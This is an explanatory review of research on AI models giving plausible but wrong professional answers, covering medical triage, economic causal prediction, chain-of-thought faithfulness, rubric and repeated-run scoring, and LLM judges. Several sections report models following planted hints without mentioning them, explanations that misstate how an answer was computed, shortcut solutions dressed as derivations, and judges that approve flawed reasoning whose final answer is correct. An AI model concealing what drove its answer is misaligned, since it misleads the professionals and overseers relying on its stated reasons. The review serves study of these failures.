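# Plausible reasoning, wrong conclusions: what evaluations of AI in professional and research work have found

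## What counts as a plausible but wrong answer

When a doctor, lawyer or analyst asks a large language model a professional question, the reply usually contains a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or finding, and a rationale, which is the stated reasons for that conclusion. A plausible but wrong answer is a wrong conclusion whose rationale looks sound to a competent reader. Researchers have looked for such answers in medicine, law, tax, finance, mathematics and scientific research. The problem matters because few professionals have time to redo the work behind every answer, and many will judge an answer by its rationale.

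A test of medical triage from January 2026 contains a clear example. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, and asked for a short explanation and one of four levels of urgency. One case described a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. Blood oxygen was 93–94%. Peak flow, the speed at which the patient can blow air out, was 320 against a personal best of 520. Blood carbon dioxide was slightly high at 46 mmHg. People in an asthma attack breathe fast and normally clear carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring. Together, these readings point to impending respiratory failure, and the right advice is to go to the emergency department.

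In 13 of 16 runs the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one explanation it wrote, "You can still speak in full sentences and aren't using accessory muscles", and added that the attack did not look immediately life-threatening. Those are real clinical signs that a doctor would also check, but the tool was wrong to let them outweigh the blood gas and the peak flow. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the hospital's announcement of the study, the tool identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in one asthma explanation and still advised waiting.

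The example is atypical of how the tool handled emergencies. The tool underrated the emergency in 5 of 32 runs of a diabetic scenario and in none of 128 runs covering stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. Mount Sinai's headline finding, that the tool underrated more than half of emergencies, covers only the asthma and diabetes scenarios. Across all six scenarios, the tool underrated the emergency in 33 of 192 runs, or about 17%.

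### Accuracy and the quality of the reasons

A conclusion can be right or wrong, and its rationale can be sound or flawed, which gives four combinations. The table shows invented counts of each for two imaginary models.

| Conclusion | Rationale | Term | Model A (invented, of 100) | Model B (invented, of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Well-supported right answer | 74 | 52 |
| Right | Flawed | Right answer with flawed reasoning | 6 | 28 |
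| Wrong | Looks sound | Plausible but wrong answer | 4 | 17 |
| Wrong | Visibly flawed | Plainly wrong answer | 16 | 3 |

Both models score 80% against an answer key. Suppose a busy reader accepts only the answers whose reasons look good. With Model A, the reader accepts 78 answers, and 4 of them (about 5%) are wrong. With Model B, the reader accepts 69 answers, 17 of them (about 25%) wrong, and also rejects 28 right answers. Accuracy depends only on the conclusions, so it cannot distinguish the two models.

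"Sound" has a looser meaning in the table than in logic, where a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. Here, a rationale looks sound if a competent reader finds no error in the stated reasons. The model may still have left something out or, as with the asthma patient, weighed the signs incorrectly.

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, sorted real answers in a similar way. They removed the final answer from about 65,000 reasoning texts by six models and had another language model infer which option the remaining text led to. Among wrong answers in English, the reasoning failed to support the model's stated answer only 3 to 13% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the reasons would have accepted most of the wrong answers. Some of those texts surely contained false statements that an expert would have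 caught, so the figures give only an upper limit on how many wrong answers were plausible. The questions tested general knowledge, mostly history and politics, and the automated grader matched human annotators on only 62.5% of a 24-item check.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes cases of the opposite mismatch, in which a model reasoned accurately towards the right option and then chose a different one. A careful reader has a fair chance of noticing that the answer doesn't match the reasoning.

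### Inverted conclusions

An inverted conclusion is the opposite of what the evidence supports, such as "raises" instead of "lowers". It can do more harm than a vague or missing answer because it gives the reader a reason to act in the wrong direction. A reader who gets a vague answer goes back to the sources, and one who gets no answer keeps the existing plan. An inverted conclusion is also hard to notice. Two memos on a minimum-wage increase, one concluding that it reduces hiring and the other that it sustains hiring, can discuss the same variables and literature and differ in only a few words.

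Economics is a good field for measuring plausible but wrong answers, because published studies report the direction of an effect and theory can often explain either direction. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 models could predict if a policy or event had raised an outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects in a particular setting. In one task, the models also received a real finding from a related study. Their mean accuracy was about 75% over 415 pairs of studies. On the 124 pairs where the two studies had reached different results, it was 44%, compared with 56% when the models saw no related finding. When shown the finding, the models repeated its result in 44% of their answers on these pairs. Seeing it lowered accuracy more, by about 17 percentage points, on the 50 pairs where the effect fully reversed.

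So a true and relevant piece of evidence made the answers worse. Lee and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling a plausible finding from a portable one, meaning one that still holds in the new setting. People find this hard too. Three economists who tried a small sample scored 47% on the conflicting pairs, while the commercial models scored 36% on the same questions. The strongest model in the full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81% on such pairs, so the weakness varies a great deal between models.

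Errors of direction can also be biased toward one side. In a follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined questions on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets expect different results. Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the published result matched the interventionist expectation, with average accuracy of 70%, against 60% when it matched the free-market one. The most recent models showed less of this bias, and a few leaned slightly the other way. Lee, Yun and colleagues argue that the bias is harmful because users will probably take such an answer for a summary of the evidence, when it partly reflects a prior absorbed in training. That seems right, though the experiment didn't test how users interpret the answers.

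### The difference from fabrication

Fabricated facts and citations, often called hallucinations, are a separate fault. A reader can search for a court case or journal article and find that it does not exist. The asthma answer contained no such fabrication, so a tool that checked every citation and quoted measurement would have passed it.

The two faults can occur together, but a low rate of one is weak evidence about the other. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The physicians flagged an invented fact in one of 450 ratings. On exam questions, the same three models were easy to push into wrong answers, as described below. In the economics test, Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort the explanations behind wrong predictions.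 The most common fault, in 26% of them, was applying a finding to a new setting without checking whether it held there. Unsupported claims about the study in question, the category nearest to fabrication, appeared in 17.5%.

### Where a rationale comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one and adds it to the text. So-called reasoning models have extra training to write a long intermediate text, a chain of thought, before they answer. That text becomes part of the input for everything after it, so it can change the answer, and it often improves accuracy.

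But the text does not record the calculations inside the network that select each token. When a user asks for reasons, the model generates them the same way it generates any other text. Its training data contain many human explanations, so it is good at writing the kind of explanation that would normally accompany the answer. Nothing in this procedure requires the explanation to match the calculations that produced the answer.

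A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it computed, even in simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, in which a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a known approximate total. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

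An explanation is unfaithful if it does not describe what produced the answer. It can still be a valid argument for a right answer, as when a model says it solved an arithmetic problem by the schoolbook method but actually used another. A faithful explanation can also be wrong, if the model relied on the bad reason it gave.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that chains of thought improve results but says that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would, and thinks it more productive to ask what such models can do. Bubeck's case is strong for mathematics, where anyone competent can check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it. Nobody can check a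 triage decision or a policy forecast that way when it is made. Readers then rely on the stated reasons to judge when the model might fail, and those reasons are a poor guide if they played no part in the answer.

### Experiments with planted influences

Researchers can test for unfaithful explanations without looking inside a model. They change something in the prompt that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed. If the answer changes and the explanation gives only other reasons, it has left out a cause.

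In one version of the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks and that the models never mentioned the ordering. The models wrote detailed arguments for whichever option they had chosen.

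Those models wrote chains of thought only on request. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young's review of the experiment in *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer on average than those that did. A long, detailed chain of thought is therefore not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

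Young then ran the same six hints on 12 newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. Acknowledgement ranged from 40% to 90%, which suggests that training makes a large difference. However, three ways of classifying the same texts gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87% of their thinking texts but in only about 29% of the answers that followed. This gap matters more in practice, because many products show the user only the answer or a summary of the thinking.

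In medicine, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 licensing-exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points from a baseline of 86% to 92%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases but still followed it. Such a blunt hint is close to an instruction, so the result probably overstates how easily a stray remark in a patient's notes would sway these models. Planting a bias towards one answer position, as Turpin and colleagues had done earlier, now had almost no effect. All three models date from 2025 and have since had successors.

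The same study blanked out, one at a time, the passages of each question that a model had quoted as its reasons. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In the other cases, the model may not have needed the passage, or the rest of the question may have repeated the same information. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing a single step cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

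Stated reasons still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its behaviour in other cases. About 7% of explanations from leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong, compared with about 15% for small models. Barez and colleagues also relay a warning that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness. A professional can reasonably treat the rationale as an argument to check against the evidence, rather than as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

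### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to study how often this happens in expert work, and each has limitations. Experts who read the reasoning can find flawed rationales behind right answers, but they cannot tell whether the stated reasons led to the answer. Researchers can test that by altering the question or the evidence, though they have mostly done so on short exam-style questions. Agents are models that work in a loop, using tools and reading the results. Researchers can read the record of an agent's steps, called a trace, to find where an investigation went wrong. Grading open-ended work against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts, comes closer to real assignments, but the grader is often another language model whose reliability also needs checking. Trials with professionals measure whether people catch the errors or accept them. Incidents and surveys from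 products in use show what happened outside the laboratory, but seldom how often.

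## How these errors are measured, and how far the graders can be trusted

### Marking the final answer

Most published accuracy figures come from comparing a model's final answer with an answer key. This takes little effort and leaves little to the grader's opinion. A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam. For open-ended questions, researchers usually give a language model the answer and the key and ask whether they agree, which models judge well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark about 59,000 answers against a key. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible.

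The answer key itself can be wrong, as reviewers have found with a standard set of medical exam questions and with physicists' own solutions. A bigger limitation is that marking against a key doesn't assess the reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often right answers came from shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if, at the step the problem was meant to test, the model guessed, searched numerically or asserted a remembered formula instead of deriving the result. Depending on the model, between 8% and 44% of correct answers were shortcuts.

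Ren and colleagues then calculated a "derivation-adjusted accuracy", the share of problems that a model answered correctly without a shortcut. GPT-5.5 had the highest ordinary accuracy (48.1%), followed by Kimi-K3 (46.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.0%). After the adjustment, Kimi-K3 led (41.7%), followed by Gemini (40.4%) and GPT-5.5 (38.0%). Shortcuts appeared in about 2% of solutions on textbook problems and 37% on the hardest set.

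Some shortcuts are sound arguments, however. In one example, the task was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to find roughly where the primes must lie, tested nearby numbers and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. Another solution contains the sentence "I will bet on a small solution I missed", which is plainly a guess. The published percentages include both kinds of solution, so they overstate how often a right answer lacked support.

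A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer by a valid argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 solutions that had the right answer but contained an error, and only two of them lacked a valid argument for that answer. In eight of the others, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it before concluding. Seven had errors in side claims, and another seven had slips in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion.

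### Scoring the steps

To mark the reasoning itself, a grader needs some idea of what good reasoning on the question would contain. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, had ten medical experts write this down for 500 difficult questions, covering areas such as diagnosis, treatment and pharmacology. The resulting test is called MedThink-Bench. For each question, the score is

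reasoning score = (expert steps found in the model's rationale) ÷ (all expert steps for that question)

and a model's overall score is the average over the 500 questions.

A case from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues shows how the formula scores a plausible but wrong answer. A 62-year-old man develops a fever, a purulent cough and signs of pneumonia on an X-ray after a week in hospital for a stroke. The question asks which microorganism is the most likely cause. The experts listed three steps: the fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection; pneumonia that begins a week after admission is probably hospital-acquired; and the most common cause in a patient like this one, who is not on a ventilator, is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B made the first two points but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, noting correctly that it can also cause hospital-acquired pneumonia. The answer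 was wrong, and the reasoning scored 2/3.

Each step counts equally, although here the missing step decided the answer. The formula measures only coverage, so a rationale that contains all three expert steps and adds a false fourth can still score 3/3, even if the false step leads to the conclusion. A brief rationale also loses marks for any expert step that the model left unstated.

A model can score well on coverage and poorly on accuracy. The experts gave their highest reasoning score, 0.76, to MedGemma-27B, a small medical model that answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of medical reasoning, because some models reached right answers through flawed reasoning and some wrong answers had partly valid rationales. That is fair, but the scores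 also suggest that a model's rationales can include most of the expected steps even when its answers are often wrong.

### Rubrics

Graders often use a rubric for work such as a legal memo or a financial analysis, because it has no single right answer and experts could reach a good one by different routes. A criterion might require the answer to identify a particular exclusion in a contract or to take a figure from the correct year. A rubric is more flexible than a fixed sequence of steps, and it can cover both the conclusion and the reasons for it.

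A model's reported score depends heavily on how the tester combines the criteria. The tester can report the share of criteria the model met, or use the stricter all-pass rate, which credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, uses the all-pass rate for GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents and has 1,275 criteria written by experts. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, achieved 33.2%.

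A model can meet most of the criteria and still miss at least one on two thirds of its tasks. If a task has 12 criteria and a model has a 91% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 12 only about 32% of the time. The all-pass rate is more useful to someone who wants to use the work without checking it, while the share of criteria met better indicates how much correction the work will need.

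A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, so an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact or damaging advice that no criterion mentions. In its version of a legal test by the software company Harvey, Artificial Analysis now has graders also compare each piece of work with the source documents. Work with a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. However, this check doesn't address wrong inferences that the rubric misses.

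### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most published scores are estimates of single-run accuracy, the chance that one attempt is right. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that k attempts are all right. If a model answers correctly in c of n recorded runs, then

pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c correct ones) ÷ (ways to choose k runs from all n)

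A model that gets a question right in five of six runs has a single-run accuracy of 83%. Its pass^4, which counts a success only if all four runs are right, is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs from six avoid the failed run. Its pass@4, which counts a success if at least one of four runs is right, is 100%.

*Humanity's First Exam* applies pass^4 to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct runs out of 16.

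| Model | Single-run accuracy | All 16 runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points on a single run, but by 29 points when all 16 runs must succeed. About 4 points of its shortfall come from refusals, which the test counts as failures. Models often did better with more time to reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scored 35% at low effort and 68% at its highest setting.

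These percentages do not carry over to professional work. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. But the arithmetic applies to any repeated task. A model that is right on 98% of independent cases will get all 50 out of 50 right only about 36% of the time.

Repeated runs can also mislead, because a model that makes the same mistake every time looks dependable. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. The rest came from questions on which its results varied, which asking again can expose. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 13 of 16 runs. Two of the 16 runs picked at random would both have been wrong 65% of the time, and a user who compared them might have felt reassured.

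### Credit for declining to answer

Ordinary marking gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. But a professional would much rather be told "I don't know" than be given a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields including law, health and business, therefore subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise declining to answer.

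The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. It is easy to misread as the share of all responses that are wrong. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 10, has a rate of 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, although only 20% of its responses were wrong.

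The rate varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the test, at 67, with 79% of its answers right. Those two figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so even this model gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer.

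A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The test covers only recall of facts, and missing facts were not the problem in the asthma case.

Models decline problems more often when their instructions allow it. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them reply that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest wording, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, up from none. Their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but most of the lost marks had come from shortcuts, and the share of problems solved without one fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The loss was greater in physics, where the models gave up on some problems that they could have solved properly.

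Companies' models also differ in how often they hedge when they fail a question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so readers can't tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning.

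### Agreement between graders

Once marking depends on judgement, the first check is whether two graders reach the same verdict. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because graders who flag few answers will agree on most of them by chance. Inter-rater agreement, or kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 rationales and flag those with a serious error. They both flag the same 15, both accept the same 75, and each flags 5 that the other accepts, so they agree on 90 of the 100. Each reviewer flags 20%, so by chance they would both flag 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8), agreeing on 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

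Now suppose errors are rarer. Both reviewers flag 2, neither flags 88, and each again flags 5 alone. Agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls to about 0.23, because when one reviewer flags an error, the other usually does not. Serious errors are rare in many professional tests, so 90% agreement by itself is weak evidence that reviewers flag the same errors.

With many possible labels, chance agreement is low, so kappa is close to the raw agreement rate. When Kelly and colleagues had two language models classify the causes of wrong answers, the models agreed 84% of the time and kappa was 0.81. This shows that the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong if both graders tend to make the same mistakes.

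### Language models as graders

Many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, because experts are slow. In the MedThink-Bench study, expert marking took about 62 hours on average, while GPT-4o-mini did the same job in 52 minutes for less than a dollar. How far the judge's marks can be trusted depends largely on what it is given to work from.

Zhou and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with and without the experts' reasoning steps. With the steps, it checked the rationale for each one, and its scores followed the experts' closely, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 across 12 models (1 would be a perfect match). Without them, it had to work out what steps the question required, and the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27. Its scores were also far too high, between 0.82 and 0.91 for every model, while the experts' scores ran from 0.45 to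 0.76. GPT-4o-mini was already a small and ageing model, so a stronger judge might do better without the steps. Even with them, GPT-4o-mini made mistakes, once giving credit for an idea that the model being graded had considered and then rejected.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested stronger models on much easier material. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer correct. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed a premise from the problem, or substituted a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lose marks.

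The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves, but they did far worse at grading the damaged solutions. OpenAI's o1 detected that something was wrong in 25% of them, GPT-5 in 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that justified its answer with a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited the student with an equation the student had never written.

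For comparison, 195 members of the public solved 81% of a set of easier problems and correctly graded 75% of the damaged solutions. People also did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step. This is perhaps the most debatable of the four flaws, since graders often let a competent student skip a step.

Sun and colleagues think that the models check whether the final answer is right and let that influence how they judge the reasoning. They tested this on four open-weight models by taking flawed solutions that the models had approved and adding 1 to the final answer. The reasoning stayed the same, but the models rejected between 50% and 87% of the altered solutions. This is strong evidence that many of the verdicts depended on the answer, at least in mathematics.

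A grader with this habit will do badly on right answers with flawed reasoning. It will catch a plausible but wrong answer if it can work out the right one, which is easy in school mathematics and often hard in medicine. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on medical reasoning. A small model recommended the next step in 40 real paediatric urology cases and explained why. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of its reasoning, and eight language models judged the same segments without a reference.

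The judges accepted at least 82% of the segments that the physicians had accepted, but rejected only between 4% (Qwen3-30B) and 43% (GPT-5.4-mini) of those that the physicians had faulted. One patient had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening. The model cited these facts correctly and moved towards reassurance with no further imaging, whereas the physician wanted an assessment of the urine stream, follow-up imaging and possibly surgery to widen the opening. The physicians applied a strict standard, faulting even statements that were hedged or only partly true, while the judges had to say whether each step was correct. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different standards, but a judge that rejects only 4% of faulted statements is still close to useless as a safeguard.

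Kohli and colleagues propose an alternative in which a language model labels only the links between statements, and a separate program then checks whether each statement traces back to the facts of the case. This method caught 51% to 64% of the faulted segments but accepted only 52% to 59% of the sound ones. Tossing a coin would score 50% on both. The method also checks only whether a statement is supported, not whether it is true, so a conclusion that follows from a false premise will pass.

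A panel of three language models produced the shortcut rates in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Ren and colleagues compared the panel with subject experts on about 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They agreed on 75% of the solutions, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.45. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumber the false alarms. But the two kinds of error partly cancel, so the panel flagged 32% of the solutions, close to the experts' 35%. The totals may be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Only one expert labelled each solution, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have agreed.

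Giving the judge the right answer does not solve the problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, having the reference answer did not make a monitoring model better at finding errors in solutions that had reached that answer. Giving the judge experts' reasoning steps did help in MedThink-Bench, but such steps exist only for questions that experts have already worked through. In tests that reverse the evidence, some judges have given good marks to answers that ignored the reversal.

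Researchers are also trying judges that can look things up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary judge has only the text it is given and what it learned in training. It cannot confirm that a dose matches current prescribing information or that a cited paper supports a claim, and it may mark down a valid approach that it does not recognise. An agent judge can search for the document or rerun the calculation before giving a verdict. The survey compared five such judges on three existing benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answers as people do, so they show little about how well it finds and uses missing evidence.

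## Clinicians reading the model's reasoning

Someone with medical training has to read the reasons for a diagnosis to judge whether they are right. In some studies, clinicians have read the rationale for every answer, while in others they have read only the rationales for wrong answers, to find the step where the reasoning failed. Reading only those takes far less work, but it misses flawed reasoning that led to a right answer.

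### Right diagnoses with flawed reasons

An early study of the first kind, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images. It used 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz that shows a medical picture and offers a choice of answers. The model had to describe the picture, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, marked each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

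GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, not significantly different from the model, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But they found a flaw in at least one part of the rationale for 35.5% of the model's right answers, or about 60 answers, which is more than the 38 questions it got wrong. The flaws were most common in the descriptions of the pictures (27.2% of right answers), followed by reasoning (12.4%) and recalled knowledge (8.9%).

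In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, pictured from different angles, came from the same disease. In another it reached the right answer without a sound reason for ruling out the Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye sign that looks similar but has a very different cause. The second flaw is more worrying because the same reasoning could lead to a wrong diagnosis in another patient. Other flaws were probably harmless, since a physician could mark part of the model's explanation as only partially correct for missing minor details.

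The rate also depends on who reads the rationales. When a second physician marked the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for the reasoning but 0.47 for the picture descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Across the specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in the model's rationales. Jin and colleagues suggest the two abilities may be related, but with only one physician per specialty, differences between the specialties could also explain the pattern.

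### Errors in real clinical notes

Doctors' notes are longer and messier than quiz questions, and they mix facts with provisional impressions. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions about notes on real cancer patients and explain each answer step by step. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and OpenAI has replaced it several times, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because the reviewers read every response and checked whether the errors affected the advice.

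The study had two stages. In the first, GPT-4 answered 15 questions about each of 40 notes on breast or pancreatic cancer, giving 600 responses. These questions only required it to extract information. In the second, it gave 822 responses about 24 patients with prostate cancer at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers removed the doctors' assessments and plans from these patients' notes, and some questions were about what to do next. Two annotators read each response and looked for the first clinically invalid step, which they classified using an error tree the team had built from an initial 150 responses.

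| Main branch | Kind of fault | Specific errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Irrelevant information | Misunderstanding the question; repeating appropriate answers; inventing information |
| Comprehension | Drift | Wandering off the topic |
| Reasoning | An incorrect step | Factual error; anchoring bias (too much emphasis on one piece of information); misreading caused by the layout of the note |
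| Reasoning | A missing step | Confirmation bias (not checking that the information suits the answer); premature closure (an appropriate answer without enough evidence); stark omission (ignoring information needed for the answer) |

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.85 at every level of the tree. But the labels describe only the written reasons, and the reasoning branch is broad enough to include plain factual errors, which other studies count as gaps in knowledge.

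Kenaston and colleagues' headline figures are that GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its interpretations and that 85.4% of the errors were in reasoning, but they do not say which responses each figure covers. The 23.1% fits the two stages combined. The error rate was 27.4% in the first stage, which implies about 20% for the prostate notes. The 85.4% probably covers the prostate notes alone, where reasoning accounted for between 77% and 93% of errors, depending on the task. In the first stage, it accounted for 96.7%. Kenaston and colleagues also count 129 flawed responses out of 600 in that stage, which would be 21.5% rather than 27.4%, and do not explain the difference. The safest summary is that about one response in four or five contained an error.

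In the prostate notes, between 20% and 27% of responses to the simple task of extracting information contained an error. Questions that required some analysis had fewer errors, and recommendations about managing the disease had more. However, recommendations as a whole did not differ significantly from extraction once the researchers adjusted for other features of the questions.

Clinicians rated 487 recommendations without seeing the error labels. They compared each one with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines, a standard American reference, and scored its likely effect on the patient from 1 (may be harmful) to 5 (acceptable in practice). Recommendations with a reasoning error scored lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and stark omission were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations.

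Kenaston and colleagues propose monitoring the quality of a model's reasoning as an early warning of unsafe advice. They found a link between the two, but it exists partly because a wrong step in the reasoning is often what makes the advice wrong. The warning would help only if a reader could spot the wrong step before knowing that the advice was bad, which the study did not test. When three language models used the same error tree as the annotators, they matched the annotators' classification on only 25% to 44% of the flawed responses. The study also does not report how often oncologists make similar errors with the same notes.

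### When the question is at fault

A model can also lose marks because the question is faulty. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examines MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its compilers took the questions from public websites in 2020. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, missed 63 of the 1,273 test questions. Liu and colleagues traced each of the 63 to its source question bank.

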